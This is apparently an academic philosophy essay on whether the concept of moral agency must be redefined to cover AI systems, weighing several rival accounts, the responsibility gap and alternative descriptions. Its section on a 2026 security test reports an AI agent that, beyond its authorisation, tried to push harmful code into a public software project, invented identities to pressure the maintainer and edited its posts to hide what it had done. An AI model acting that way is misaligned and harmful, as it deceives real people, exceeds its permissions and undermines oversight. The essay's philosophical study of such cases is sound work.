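### Three tests of sameness

Vargas's proposal and the replies to Strawson suggest three tests for whether a new account is still about moral agency:

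1. **Clear cases.** Does it agree with ordinary judgement about beings that people find easy to classify?
2. **Inferences.** Does calling something a moral agent still imply what it implied before?
3. **The job.** Does the concept do the same work in moral life?

Agreement on cases, which comes from Carnap's requirement of similarity, isn't enough to make two concepts the same, because different concepts can apply to the same things. W. V. Quine pointed out that all creatures with hearts may also have kidneys, yet having a heart isn't the same as having kidneys. Complete agreement isn't necessary either, as the whale shows.

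The inferences come from Himma's view that accountability is part of the concept of moral agency. In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, he quotes an encyclopedia's description of moral agents as those "expected to meet the demands of morality". So a moral agent has duties and is answerable for how it meets them. Neither inference involves consciousness or free will, so the test doesn't rule out the newer accounts in advance.

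The third test draws most on Haslanger and Prinzing, and its result depends on how we describe the concept's job. "Helping people prevent harm" is too broad, because the concept of a weak riverbank does that too. "Picking out conscious beings with free will" would rule out every rival to the traditional account from the start. A fair description has to explain a distinction that nearly everyone draws. We ask an adult who screams at a driver for fun to stop and explain himself, but we only soothe a screaming infant, even if both cause the same accident. So the concept's job is to separate those to whom we can address moral demands from those we can only look after, restrain or repair.

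#### The outcome-based account

Floridi and Sanders disagree with ordinary judgement about two clear cases, the dog and an infant that learns over several months that screaming brings its parents. The infant would count as a moral agent on their account, since it passes their tests and its screams can distract a driver.

These accounts keep at most part of the inference from moral agency to duties. Floridi applies rules from a professional code to programs, but a rule for a program may only be a specification that its designers have to meet. We require a bridge to carry ten tonnes without thinking that the bridge has a duty to do so. The accounts also drop the inference from moral agency to answerability entirely by separating moral agency from responsibility.

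People also use the concept for a new purpose, to decide what to monitor, modify or delete, which is how they deal with things they can't address demands to. By all three tests, then, Floridi and Sanders have changed the concept, and they come close to saying so when they speak of "expanding the definition".

Floridi could reply that the narrower concept is not as old as it looks. He says that Greek philosophers found it reasonable to trace good or evil to a source other than human beings. In Plato's *Laws*, an animal that kills someone can stand trial, and a stone or beam that kills has to be thrown over the border. But nobody in the *Laws* expects a stone to have reasons for falling. The Greeks could banish a deadly object and still see it differently from a murderer, and their idea of a murderer is the one that matches the modern idea of a moral agent.

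In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers describes how to check such results by forbidding the disputed word and seeing what the two sides still disagree about. If Himma and Floridi could not say "moral agent", they would agree that an email filter learns and can hide an important message, that it deserves no blame, and that somebody should fix it. They would still disagree about whether anything is an agent apart from a level of abstraction, but that dispute also covers thermostats and pendulums. They would have almost nothing left to argue about regarding the filter's moral position. Himma and Semler, by contrast, would still disagree about whether a being that had never felt anything could understand why cruelty is wrong.

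#### The appearance-based account

Coeckelbergh agrees with ordinary judgement on the clear cases, because he compares everything with a free, rational and self-aware agent. He also keeps the link with responsibility. In ordinary moral thinking, he says, if we perceive moral agency in someone, we also hold that person responsible. People would still address demands to those they regard as moral agents, so the concept would serve the same purpose.

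Coeckelbergh compares moral life with the theatre, where we don't ask whether a good actor really has his character's desires. The comparison helps show why he need not have changed the concept. An audience that thinks Iago is a villain uses "villain" in its ordinary sense, but applies it within a story. Likewise, people who hold a robot "virtually" responsible can use "responsible" in its ordinary sense. But the usual consequences don't follow. The audience doesn't expect anyone to arrest the actor, and Coeckelbergh says that virtual responsibility should not lead to real punishment.

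The result would be different if he were saying that a moral agent is whatever appears to be one, because people would then lose the distinction between being a moral agent and seeming to be one. Suppose a man discovers that his closest friend has been informing on him to the police for years. He will probably say that she was never really his friend, which he couldn't say if friendship consisted in appearing friendly. Defining moral agency by appearance would be just as far from the ordinary concept.

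Most of Coeckelbergh's article supports the milder reading. He says that we can remain agnostic about what goes on inside the machine, which makes sense only if something may be going on there. He also says that how others appear matters more in moral life than who "really" has agency. On this reading, he neither changes the definition of moral agency nor offers a rival theory of what it consists in, so a traditionalist can object that he leaves that question unanswered but not that he answers a different one.

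#### The practice-based account

Behdadi's account keeps both inferences, since competent participants can recognise norms as applying to them and answer for violations. It also still separates those we can call to account from those we have to exempt. But it changes the basis of moral agency. An ability now matters because the practice requires it, so free choice and conscious deliberation are no longer required for their own sake.

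The dog is the only clear case that Behdadi's account classifies differently, and it gives dogs only a degree of moral agency, primarily among other dogs. This change resembles the reclassification of the whale, but Behdadi supports it with evidence about play bows and gentle biting. Without the words "moral agent", Behdadi and a sceptic would still disagree about whether the dog Jethro grasps that he bit too hard or has merely learned how to keep a game going. They can watch more dogs to find out. People don't usually settle disputes about a word by observation, so Behdadi and the sceptic are probably using the same concept.

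Vargas's view still seems to be about responsibility even though it leaves out libertarian freedom, which a traditionalist may consider essential to deserving blame. By the same standard, the practice-based account is a rival theory of moral agency, at least where it defines moral agency by competence. If it instead counted anything a community chose to blame as a moral agent, it would fail the first test, because babies would count whenever a community blamed them.

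### Six cases

Applying the definitions to particular beings makes the differences easier to see. Some of these verdicts are extrapolations, because the philosophers did not discuss every case.

| | Traditional (Himma) | Outcome-based (Floridi and Sanders) | Appearance-based (Coeckelbergh) | Practice-based (Behdadi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Infant | No | Yes, if observed long enough | No | Not yet |
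| Dog | No | Yes | Not to most people | To a degree |
| Company | Disputed | Yes | Unclear | Arguably |
| Speed bump | No | No | No | No |
| AI agent in a 2026 security test | Unproven | Yes, at some levels | Depends on what people know | Untested |

The company is not a clear case for anyone, so how an account classifies it can't show that the account has changed the concept. Floridi counts organisations as agents because they interact with their surroundings, make their own decisions and revise their strategies. A company can also receive a complaint, give reasons, apologise and change its policy, which looks like participation in a responsibility practice, though its staff do all of this on its behalf. Himma ties moral agency to consciousness, which counts against the company unless the minds of its members are enough. If the high ratings for corporations in Ladak and colleagues' survey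 reflect the ordinary concept, a traditionalist who excludes companies also departs from it.

#### The security test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests what advanced AI models can do. In July 2026 it gave AI agents a difficult cybersecurity challenge, with internet access and some of the usual safeguards switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several identities to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the request in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and AISI found no evidence that it had caused real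 harm.

The agent responded to people, took unprompted steps, changed its tactics when it met resistance, and could have done harm, so to an outside observer it meets Floridi and Sanders's definition. Someone who could inspect the whole system might disagree, because the model behind such an agent normally stays fixed while it works, and only the record of past events grows. At that level it resembles Menace, whose rules stayed the same while its beads changed. Whether the agent was morally evil depends on how people set the threshold, because it stayed within a limit on damage but exceeded one on attempts to deceive.

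On Himma's account, we would have to know whether the agent was conscious, chose freely and understood that deceiving the maintainer was wrong. Its conduct doesn't establish any of these. AISI says it can't yet be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed that it was in a fictional test. That uncertainty is mainly about a possible excuse. An actor who fires a loaded gun because she thinks it is a prop may not be to blame, but she is still a moral agent. Likewise, if the agent thought the maintainer was fictional, that wouldn't show it was incapable of doing wrong.

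The appearance-based account has trouble with the invented identities. If the maintainer took them for real people, several moral agents appeared to be pressuring him or her. Coeckelbergh says that people who are deceived into thinking a machine is human will treat it as a moral agent and hold it responsible. But the maintainer would have been blaming several people who didn't exist for what one program did. Once people learn what was behind the identities, they can ask whether the program itself appears free and aware of what it did. Some may see a schemer, and others a program that tried everything it could to finish its task.

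On the practice-based account, the agent's response to the objection matters. By concealing what it had done, it acted as if it expected people to blame it. Human cheats do the same, and nobody exempts them from blame for it. But the agent may only have predicted that the maintainer would reject code that looked suspicious, which doesn't require understanding why deception is wrong. Researchers could learn more by explaining to such an agent what was wrong with its conduct and seeing whether it still tried to deceive people when nobody seemed to be watching.

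## Does including artificial agents justify changing the definition?

Floridi and Sanders expanded the definition of moral agency on purpose, so showing that they changed the concept does not show that they were wrong to. Whether the change is justified depends on the reasons for it. The most common reason is that machines can do harm for which no human seems to be responsible. Others are that nobody can check whether an agent meets the traditional conditions, that philosophers fitted those conditions to human beings, and that people need a way to judge systems that affect millions of lives.

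### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. To have control, someone must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between actions. If you burn your house down while using a candle in the normal way, you are responsible, because everybody knows candles can start fires. But if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no buyer could have expected it.

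Neither rule fits a machine that keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings after leaving the factory and that nobody could have predicted the delay. The delay doesn't have to mean that the lift was flawed, since a system that learns by trial and error must make some errors. The manufacturer may be to blame if it failed to warn buyers about this, but Matthias thinks nobody can justly be held responsible for the delay itself. He considers it unrealistic for society to avoid such gaps in responsibility by giving up machines that learn.

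*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) describes a graver case, in which an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and it had reasons for what it did, such as the burden of guarding prisoners. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose the wrong targets, and they could not foresee what it would choose after learning from experience. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as officers do when they order artillery fire. But Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to hold the officer responsible if the aircraft really chose its own target.

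The remaining candidate for responsibility is the aircraft itself. Sparrow argues that we can hold something responsible only if we can imagine punishing it, and that punishment must make its target suffer. The aircraft's suffering would have to matter enough that we would feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders do not fully control them, but are too young to be fully responsible.

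Several works connect these cases with moral agency. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), for example, describes it as commonly acknowledged that denying moral agency to autonomous systems leaves a responsibility gap for their decisions. Neither Matthias nor Sparrow concludes that we could close the gap by calling the systems moral agents. Matthias says that the gap concerns the human side of the relationship between people and machines. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because they owe it to the people they kill to make sure someone can answer for the deaths.

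A new definition would not close the gap left when there is nobody to blame. On Floridi and Sanders's definition, the aircraft may well be a moral agent, but they agree that blaming it would be ridiculous. Behdadi and Munthe therefore say that this view creates a responsibility gap, since the machine does wrong and nobody is blameworthy for it. A definition as demanding as Sparrow's conditions for responsibility would let us blame the aircraft, but only if it could suffer as a person can. Such an aircraft could probably meet the traditional definition too, so we would not need a new one to include it.

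#### Is there a gap at all?

Sparrow assumes that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else is responsible for what it does. This is not true of people, since someone who hires an assassin is responsible for the murder even though the assassin acts autonomously. Sparrow could answer that this person wanted the victim dead, whereas the officer did not want anyone to kill prisoners. But people are also responsible for some harms they only risked. *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) discusses Johannes Himmelreich's argument that an officer who cannot control what the weapon does still controls the risk of harm.

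His answer works best when the officer took an unjustified risk. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are we heading towards a post responsibility era* (2022) objects that people who justifiably risk a bad outcome, without being negligent or reckless, may not be responsible if it happens. If the hospital's dosing program saves many lives but kills one patient, and the doctors were right to accept that risk, we might call the death an accident.

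Matthias says the same about a simpler case. A technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. He treats a self-steering vehicle that falls into the same hole as an example of the responsibility gap, apparently because he expects learning machines to make such cases much more common. Frequent accidents are a good reason to set up insurance or restrict the machines, but not obviously a reason to think that the machines did wrong.

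Several recent critics deny that responsibility disappears. Kiener (2025) argues that AI leaves many people responsible. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, reduces the responsibility gap to the older problems of collective agency and "many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who should answer for it. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap a "mirage" that arises when people ascribe partial agency to a system, and argues that AI concentrates responsibility on those who design, deploy and operate it. That claim is plausible when one of them made a careless choice, but it does not show that someone always did.

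People can also answer for harm without being to blame for it. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) mentions a proposal by Goetze that people are vicariously responsible for AI systems with which they are morally entangled. A software engineer might then have to explain what her program did and help repair the harm, even if she had taken all reasonable care. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* asks whether people could take on responsibility for such harm just by declaring it. Taking it on would be harder if the program were a moral agent that itself deserved the blame. Behdadi and Munthe point out that, if blame depends on desert, nobody can relieve another moral agent of blame by volunteering to take it.

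Oimann and Tollon do not take sides on whether the responsibility gap exists, but they notice that belief in it goes with a particular view of responsibility. Those who believe in the gap, such as Sparrow and Heather Roff, hold the response-independent view, on which responsibility depends on capacities such as control. Tigard and Coeckelbergh, who start from our practice of holding one another responsible, find no gap. Oimann and Tollon found no one who starts from the practice and believes in the gap, though they allow that someone could.

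This pattern weakens the case for a new definition. If responsibility depends on capacities, calling the aircraft a moral agent will not give it the capacities it lacks. And if responsibility depends on our practice, we may be able to change the practice without redefining moral agency.

The hardest cases have no operator. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes an AI that trades shares without human confirmation, using bank accounts it controls. If its maker dies and it keeps trading, it may be hard to find anybody to sue. A victim could not sue the AI either. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that an AI cannot be legally responsible because it lacks legal personhood, intent or capacity.

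People harmed by an artificial system need a fund to compensate them and a rule about who can claim from it, and neither requires the system to be a moral agent. Lawmakers could make the system a legal person, as they have done with companies, so that victims could claim money from its accounts. Courts can already order payment from a dead person's estate without supposing that the estate did anything wrong.

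### Conditions that nobody can check

Courts and regulators cannot wait for philosophers to find out whether a program is conscious. This is a practical problem even if traditionalists are right that a condition can be necessary without being easy to check.

The law already deals with similar problems. In England, a child under ten cannot be guilty of a crime. Children don't suddenly understand right and wrong on their tenth birthday, but lawmakers use age because courts can check it and it is a rough guide to what children understand. A regulator could likewise pick some observable signs and apply the same rules to every system that shows them, without claiming that moral agency consists in those signs.

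Age is a useful guide only because most children develop in similar ways. Nobody has established a comparable link between what a program says and what it understands, so a regulator who relied on what programs say might often be wrong. A new definition would not establish that link, and under it the regulator's mistakes would no longer count as mistakes.

Behdadi and Munthe think that, given this uncertainty, it is better to treat some things as moral agents when they are not than to exclude real moral agents by mistake. Whether they are right depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do.

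Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a program is a moral agent. Let *E* be the harm of wrongly excluding it and *I* the harm of wrongly including it. Including it has the lower expected harm only if 0.01 × *E* is greater than 0.99 × *I*, so wrongful exclusion must be more than 99 times as bad as wrongful inclusion. If the chance were 20 per cent, wrongful exclusion would have to be more than four times as bad.

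The argument from precaution seems stronger for moral patients than for moral agents. We may treat a being cruelly if we mistakenly deny that it can be wronged. If we mistakenly deny only that it is a moral agent, we fail to ask for its reasons or to give it the praise and blame it deserves. That would seriously insult a person, and perhaps a machine. Either way, the argument is about how to treat the machine, so it gives no reason to change what "moral agent" means.

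### A definition fitted to human beings

Floridi and Sanders object that the traditional account describes moral agents at a level of abstraction very close to the adult human. In *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, Czyszczoń (2025) reports that critics also accuse the philosopher James Moor of anthropocentrism, whose highest class of ethical agent requires consciousness and free will.

The complaint has some merit. Philosophers started with adults because adults are the clearest cases, and may have included in the definition features that only happen to belong to adults. Someone who had seen only birds, bats and insects fly might have thought that flying required flapping wings, and aeroplanes would have shown her that it doesn't. But aeroplanes count as flying because they stay up in the air under their own power, and nobody had to change the definition just to include them.

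Himma's conditions do not mention any species, and Johansson's aliens could meet all of them. A critic who thinks one of the conditions merely describes human agents has to explain why a being could act wrongly without meeting it, as Semler tries to do for consciousness. If she succeeds, traditionalists should drop the condition, for a reason that would hold even if nobody had ever built a machine. Some machine might then qualify as a moral agent.

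### Systems that act on a large scale

Medsker and Virmani (2026) point out in *The accountability vacuum* that AI agents now delete databases, advise patients and write legal documents. People cannot simply undo the mistakes such systems make. A program that advised ten million patients and gave dangerous advice to 0.1 per cent of them would endanger 10,000 people, more than any doctor is likely to treat badly in a career. Calling such a program "defective" may seem too weak.

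Other, more hopeful writers think machines could make better moral decisions than people do, for example in law or healthcare, and that we must extend the concept of moral agency to benefit from this. Behdadi and Munthe answer that it would be enough to treat the machines *as if* they were moral agents. They say that to justify a new concept, someone would have to show that people cannot get the benefits unless they really come to see machines as fellow members of the moral world.

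Evaluating a machine may not require even treating it as if it were a moral agent. Regulators judge medicines by the good and harm they do to thousands of patients, and a medicine that kills people can be a moral scandal even though the medicine is not a moral agent. Regulators can judge AI systems in a similar way. Czyszczoń proposes rating each system by its complexity, autonomy and predictability to find possible gaps in responsibility under the European Union's AI Act, which imposes stricter duties on riskier systems. He presents these ratings as part of a relational view of moral agency, but a regulator could calculate all of them without deciding whether any system is a moral agent.

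People can talk to a program, correct it and work alongside it, which they cannot do with a medicine. They therefore have to decide which of the ways they deal with each other they should extend to programs.

### Behdadi and Munthe's normative approach

Behdadi and Munthe want philosophers to discuss that decision directly. They reach this view by reviewing the debate between two accounts of moral agency. The "standard" account requires rationality, free will or autonomy, and consciousness, while the "functionalist" account requires only certain kinds of behaviour and reaction. Floridi and Sanders are the main functionalists they discuss, and Johnson is a leading defender of the standard account.

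Behdadi and Munthe find that the two sides often disagree less than they suppose. Johnson says that a moral agent must have beliefs, desires and a way of deciding between them. Behdadi and Munthe think we can understand these as dispositions, or tendencies to respond to circumstances in certain ways. A stock-trading system or AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, would then seem rational within its narrow field. They also complain that most participants assume humans have free will and ignore the long dispute over whether it is compatible with determinism. Participants also disagree about how moral agency relates to responsibility, and some assume that each can exist without the other.

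Behdadi and Munthe think this confusion leaves the debate with little practical use. Even if one side won, a hospital would still not know whether to let a program share responsibility for a patient's care.

They therefore propose that we stop asking what the conditions for moral agency are and whether machines meet them, and instead ask "how and to what extent" artificial entities should take part in practices in which we normally assume that participants are responsible moral agents. This is a question for ethics and politics. The answer for a particular machine depends on how valuable its task is, how much harm it might do, and how sharing responsibility with it would affect society.

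Behdadi and Munthe mention several models. Sven Nyholm suggests that machines which work with people could share agency and responsibility with them. John Sullins compares robots with working dogs, whose responsibilities depend on what their owners have trained them to do. For very advanced machines, Behdadi and Munthe think a better comparison may be with children, whom adults hold responsible for more as they grow up. They also expect dilemmas, such as a military robot that might be useful only if it were independent enough to be dangerous.

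#### Does it change the definition?

Behdadi and Munthe's approach sets the definition aside. They say that people could have the whole discussion without using the term "moral agent". For example, a hospital could give its dosing program a place in the weekly staff meeting without taking a position on what moral agency is. Himma and Floridi could both approve of the arrangement and still disagree about whether the program was a moral agent.

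Philosophers wanted to count machines as moral agents partly because they thought that practical questions depended on it. If people can answer those questions one by one, they have much less reason to change the definition.

It is harder to decide who should participate without asking about capacities. Imagine that a committee investigates the dosing program's overdose. It considers whether the program should give evidence, promise to be more careful, and accept some of the blame:

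- Before it relies on the program's evidence, the committee needs to know whether the explanations match what actually caused the dose.
- A promise is worth something only if the program will remember it and act on it, and if next week's software update won't erase it.
- Blame might be worthwhile if it improved the program's behaviour, but to know whether it was fair, the committee may have to ask whether the program could understand and act on moral reasons.

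The committee does not have to find out whether the program is conscious before hearing the evidence or accepting the promise. So the approach avoids some of the hardest questions, but it brings others back in a narrower form. Behdadi and Munthe accept this, and say that all the features in the traditional debate can still be relevant, but now as possible reasons for including someone in a practice or excluding them from it.

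Blame is the hardest case for the approach. If the committee members think that only those who deserve blame should receive it, they have to ask what makes someone deserve it, which is close to Himma's original question. They can skip that question only if they think good effects are enough to justify blame. Behdadi and Munthe recognise that this view would need a separate argument against desert. They also ask whether someone who justifies holding machines responsible by its social value would have to accept the same justification for infants and people with severe intellectual disabilities.

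Behdadi and Munthe raise a further difficulty, the demarcation problem. It may be hard to find a rule that keeps out machines that don't belong in a practice without also keeping out some people who do. If the committee hears only from those who can explain their decisions in words, it includes a conversational program but excludes a nurse who lost her speech after a stroke. If it hears only from those who can feel remorse, it may exclude the program, but it also excludes a doctor who feels none.

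Behdadi and Munthe are not sure how serious this is. The normative approach at least allows an answer, since the reason to include someone need not be a capacity. The nurse's colleagues owe it to her to find another way for her to take part because the outcome affects her career and reputation, but nobody owes this to the program merely because it can talk.

### Will the machine take the blame?

Joanna Bryson warns that if we treat machines as agents, we may shift the blame away from the people who designed them. Czyszczoń reports that Bryson compares AI to a car or a computer, which can be very complex without being a moral person. If the delivery robot injures a pedestrian, for example, the company can say that the robot made the decision. But the robot has no money to pay the pedestrian's medical bills, and if Sparrow is right, nobody can punish it.

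Floridi replies that an artificial agent's accountability does not reduce its creator's responsibility. This is correct as a general point about blame. If two people push a third off a wall, the second person's involvement does not halve the first's guilt. Similarly, a robot and a company could both be fully to blame for one injury.

But the total compensation is fixed. Suppose the pedestrian loses £10,000 and a court puts 15 per cent of the fault on the robot. Unless someone pays the robot's £1,500 share, she bears that part of the loss herself. The risk is real, since Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors often moved some of an AI system's share to the victim or the user.

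The law could require the company to pay the robot's share as well as its own. The pedestrian would then get her £10,000, and humans could remain fully responsible alongside the robot. But she would get the same amount if nobody had called the robot a moral agent. The reply therefore shows only that the label can be harmless under such a rule, and the objection still shows that it can do harm without one.

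Refusing to blame machines is dangerous too, because people may look for a human scapegoat instead. Matthias worried most about this injustice. It would be unfair to blame a nurse who was on duty during the overdose but could not have noticed it. That is true whether or not the program was a moral agent, and her colleagues can defend her by pointing out that she had no control over the dose.

Some victims will want someone punished but be unable to find anyone who deserves it, which John Danaher calls a "retribution gap". According to Oimann and Tollon's summary, Steven Kraaijeveld replies that our wish for retribution is a poor guide to who deserves blame.

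The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* gives a different reason for punishment. Human guilt is partly a way of correcting errors, since criticism makes us feel guilty and prompts us to revise how we see the situation. On this argument, useful robots will have a kind of "machine guilt" that does the same. Such a robot could make amends of a sort by driving more carefully after a complaint. But this would not satisfy Sparrow, because a robot can correct an error without suffering. If correction is the only aim, retraining the robot would also work, and few people would call that punishment.

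### What companies would have reason to build

If a company can reduce what it owes by selling moral agents, it has a motive to make its products qualify. Under the appearance-based account, it might give a robot a regretful voice. The outcome-based account creates a more dangerous incentive, because a program that stops learning before it is sold does not count as an agent, at least to an observer who sees only what it does after the sale. A hospital may be safer with a dosing program whose table the manufacturer has tested and locked, but the manufacturer would have a reason to leave the table unlocked so that the program could qualify as an agent.

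The law can also give companies an incentive to keep their products from counting as moral agents. If it required owners of artificial moral agents to buy expensive insurance, companies would lock their programs and make their robots sound as mechanical as possible. The problem comes from attaching legal advantages or burdens to features that a company can easily add or remove. A legislature could avoid it by attaching no such consequences to a new definition, but then the definition would not fill the gaps that were supposed to justify it.

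A traditional definition does not remove the incentive entirely, because a company could still claim that its robot was conscious and chose freely, and a court would find this hard to disprove. But making that claim true would be harder than giving the robot a regretful voice.

The practice-based account gives companies the best incentives, as long as somebody checks how the robot behaves after people criticize it. If the argument about machine guilt is right, designers have good reasons to build robots that respond to criticism. Inspectors could compare how often a robot nearly hits pedestrians before and after people complain. Its maker could then pass the test only by making the robot respond to complaints in a way that protects people.

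### Useful labels and true ones

Even if calling programs moral agents brought large benefits, a critic could object that these benefits are the wrong kind of reason to believe that the programs are moral agents. A patient may sleep better if she believes her temperature is normal, but her better sleep is not evidence that it is.

A defender can answer that she is choosing a definition, not measuring something. Many doctors count a temperature of 38°C or more as a fever because this helps them decide whom to examine, and that is a good reason to draw the line there. Brey and Carnap also judge concepts by their usefulness, so the objection cannot rule out redefining "moral agent" for a practical purpose.

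Redefining "moral agent" to include artificial agents would not change what those agents can do, which limits what we can conclude from the new definition. If doctors raised the threshold for a fever to 39 degrees, fewer patients would have a "fever", but none would feel better. Similarly, if a new definition counted an email filter as a moral agent, the filter would not become able to understand a reproach. Someone who then blamed the filter because moral agents are open to blame would be calling it a moral agent under the new definition but drawing a conclusion that depends on the old one.

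Whether the objection holds depends on what ascribing moral agency means. Behdadi recommends that people weigh the consequences before they ascribe moral agency to AI systems or withhold it. This is sensible advice if ascribing moral agency means deciding how to treat a system. But if it means judging that the system is competent to take part in a responsibility practice, the consequences are irrelevant, because they don't affect how competent the system is.

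Another option is to call a machine responsible without calling it a moral agent. Behdadi and Munthe find this idea in Bernd Stahl's work on "quasi-responsibility" and in Coeckelbergh's, where people justify calling the machine responsible by the social goals this serves. This avoids the objection about moral agency, but the same objection applies to responsibility, since on Darwall's view good consequences are the wrong kind of reason to think that anybody is responsible.

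A legislature would face the same limit. It could declare that an AI system counts as a moral agent for the purpose of compensating victims, and if this got victims their money faster, that would be a good reason for the law. But nobody could use the law to show that the system deserved resentment or that its apology expressed regret.

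## Can artificial agents be included without changing the definition?

Some things that are not moral agents, even speed bumps, have a place in moral thinking. People could likewise include artificial agents under some other description, without changing the definition of moral agency.

Several philosophers have proposed such descriptions. To replace the new definitions, a description has to do what people wanted those definitions to do, which was to show the moral importance of machines, guide their design, and help settle who is responsible for the harm they do. It also has to stay intact in ordinary use. If an engineer calls a program a "functional moral agent" and everyone else remembers only "moral agent", the meaning of "moral agent" will have changed without anyone having argued that it should.

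### Moral factors

Brey opposes calling artefacts moral agents because the wider concept hides what is distinctive about people. He argues that if "agent" also covers screwdrivers, the word loses two of its uses. It no longer picks out the ability to form beliefs and desires and then choose how to act on them, which is part of why we value human beings. It also no longer separates actions from other events, which we explain differently. We look for a neighbour's reasons when she breaks a window, but only for a cause when hail does.

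We could widen the term "moral agent" and add "responsible" or "deliberating" when we mean humans. Brey thinks this wouldn't work, because when a feature is no longer part of a concept, people don't think of it when they use the concept, and it gradually matters less to their thinking. He offers no experimental evidence for this psychological claim. If he is right, though, it counts against Floridi and Sanders, who expect people to keep distinguishing responsible moral agents from the rest.

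His alternative is *structural ethics*, the study of how people and things together produce morally good or bad results. He calls anything that helps determine such a result, or someone's moral behaviour, a *moral factor*. A dashboard light that flashes until the driver fastens her seat belt influences behaviour. A computer network that gives some users extra bandwidth at random produces an unfair result, even though it doesn't make anyone behave better or worse.

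A moral factor is positive or negative relative to a moral principle, and intentional or accidental depending on whether anyone meant it to have that effect. If the principle is that people should drive safely, a speed bump and a traffic officer are both positive, intentional factors, while a pothole that slows cars down is a positive but accidental one. Someone who dresses as a police officer and waves drivers into danger is a negative, intentional factor. Human beings can be moral factors too, so calling something a moral factor doesn't imply that it is a lesser kind of agent.

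One of Brey's examples is a system of surveillance cameras in a public place. An analyst would begin with a principle, such as privacy, and list everything that affects it, including the cameras, the software, the operators, the rules they follow, and the control room where they watch and store the images. She would then judge each part, and how the parts fit together, against that principle, and recommend changes such as better software or training. She would need to examine more than the cameras, because encrypting the recordings does little to protect privacy if visitors can walk into the control room and watch the screens.

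The same method works for the dosing program. Here the principle is that no patient should receive a dangerous dose, and the hospital might find these factors among others:

| Part of the network | Effect on safety | Did anyone intend that effect? | What it influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm that sounds when the total nears the limit | Positive | Yes | What the nurse does |
| The instruction to add half a milligram when a dose fails to ease the pain | Negative | No | The dose |
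| A green light that leads staff to trust the pump and check it less | Negative | No | What the staff do |
| A nurse who adds up the doses every hour | Positive | Yes | The dose |

This analysis would show the hospital what to change. The hospital could also begin to assign responsibility, because someone chose the half-milligram step and someone decided to fit the light. In Brey's view, only the people in the network can be responsible. If they all took reasonable care, the analysis will identify the causes of an overdose but nobody to blame, so it doesn't close the responsibility gap. A new definition of moral agency wouldn't close it either.

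Structural ethics is less able to tell machines apart. A program that discusses treatment with doctors is a moral factor, but so is oil on a road. Brey suggests the term "quasi-moral agent" for systems that can reason about right and wrong and respond to feedback on their decisions, but lack free will and can't feel blame. Conversational programs look like candidates. They also blur his division between structural ethics, which involves redesigning things, and individual ethics, which involves appealing to people to change their behavior. A program's maker can retrain it, but a user can also object to its advice, and it is hard to say whether that objection is a moral appeal or only another way of adjusting the machine.

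### Keeping the word for human beings

Fritz, Brandt, Gimpel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Moral agency without responsibility?* that we should apply "agent" and "agency", as well as "moral agent", only to human beings, so even "quasi-moral agent" would go too far for them.

Their opponents think we must call complex computer systems agents to properly describe or evaluate their interactions with people. Fritz and colleagues think we do better to distinguish the things involved, the ways they bring about effects, and the relations between them. We can then recognise that a computer's behaviour is morally important without losing sight of the people responsible for it. Instead of saying that the dosing program "decided" to give six milligrams, someone who took this advice would say that a pain score and a table of doses caused the pump to release that amount, that an engineer wrote the instruction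 that had changed the table, and that the hospital relied on the result.

Fritz and colleagues criticise Floridi, Johnson and Verbeek, whose theories differ, for tending to absorb the behaviour of computers into the concept of moral agency. Floridi plainly does this, since he counts some programs as moral agents in their own right. Verbeek does so less directly, by attributing joint agency to people and technologies. The criticism of Johnson is more surprising, because she denies that computers are moral agents. But she and Powers also describe them as surrogate agents, the kind of phrase that Fritz and colleagues want to avoid.

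Johnson and Floridi could both answer that their accounts already let an investigator list all the people and causes involved, leaving little in dispute except the word "agent". This reply somewhat weakens the claim that only a vocabulary reserved for humans can describe these cases well. The better argument for that vocabulary is that writing that a program "acts" can make a habit of leaving out its designers. The sentence is complete without them, so a reader who wants to know about them has to ask.

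The restriction to human beings is ambiguous. If "human" refers to a species, the proposal excludes more than the traditional account, which could admit Johansson's aliens. If it is shorthand for beings with certain capacities, a machine with those capacities would be an agent. The proposal may also have come too late, because companies now sell "AI agents" and the UK AI Security Institute uses the word for the systems in its incident report. "Moral agent" is less common in everyday speech, so it should be easier to protect from this wider use.

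*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that artificial systems can be intentional agents without being moral agents, like infants and complex animals. It draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who calls something an intentional system if we can ascribe purposes to it. For example, we might say that a chess program "wants" to protect its queen. The comparison fits for agency, but infants and dogs are also moral patients, and the argument doesn't show that a chess program is one.

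### Responsibility with a prefix

Stahl, in *Responsible computers?* (2006), sets agency aside and asks about responsibility. Philosophers had usually argued that whether a computer can be responsible depends on whether it has the characteristics of a person or an agent. Stahl replies that responsibility is something people ascribe in particular social settings and for particular purposes. He concludes that we should ask whether ascribing it to a computer would serve those purposes, and he calls responsibility ascribed on this basis "quasi-responsibility".

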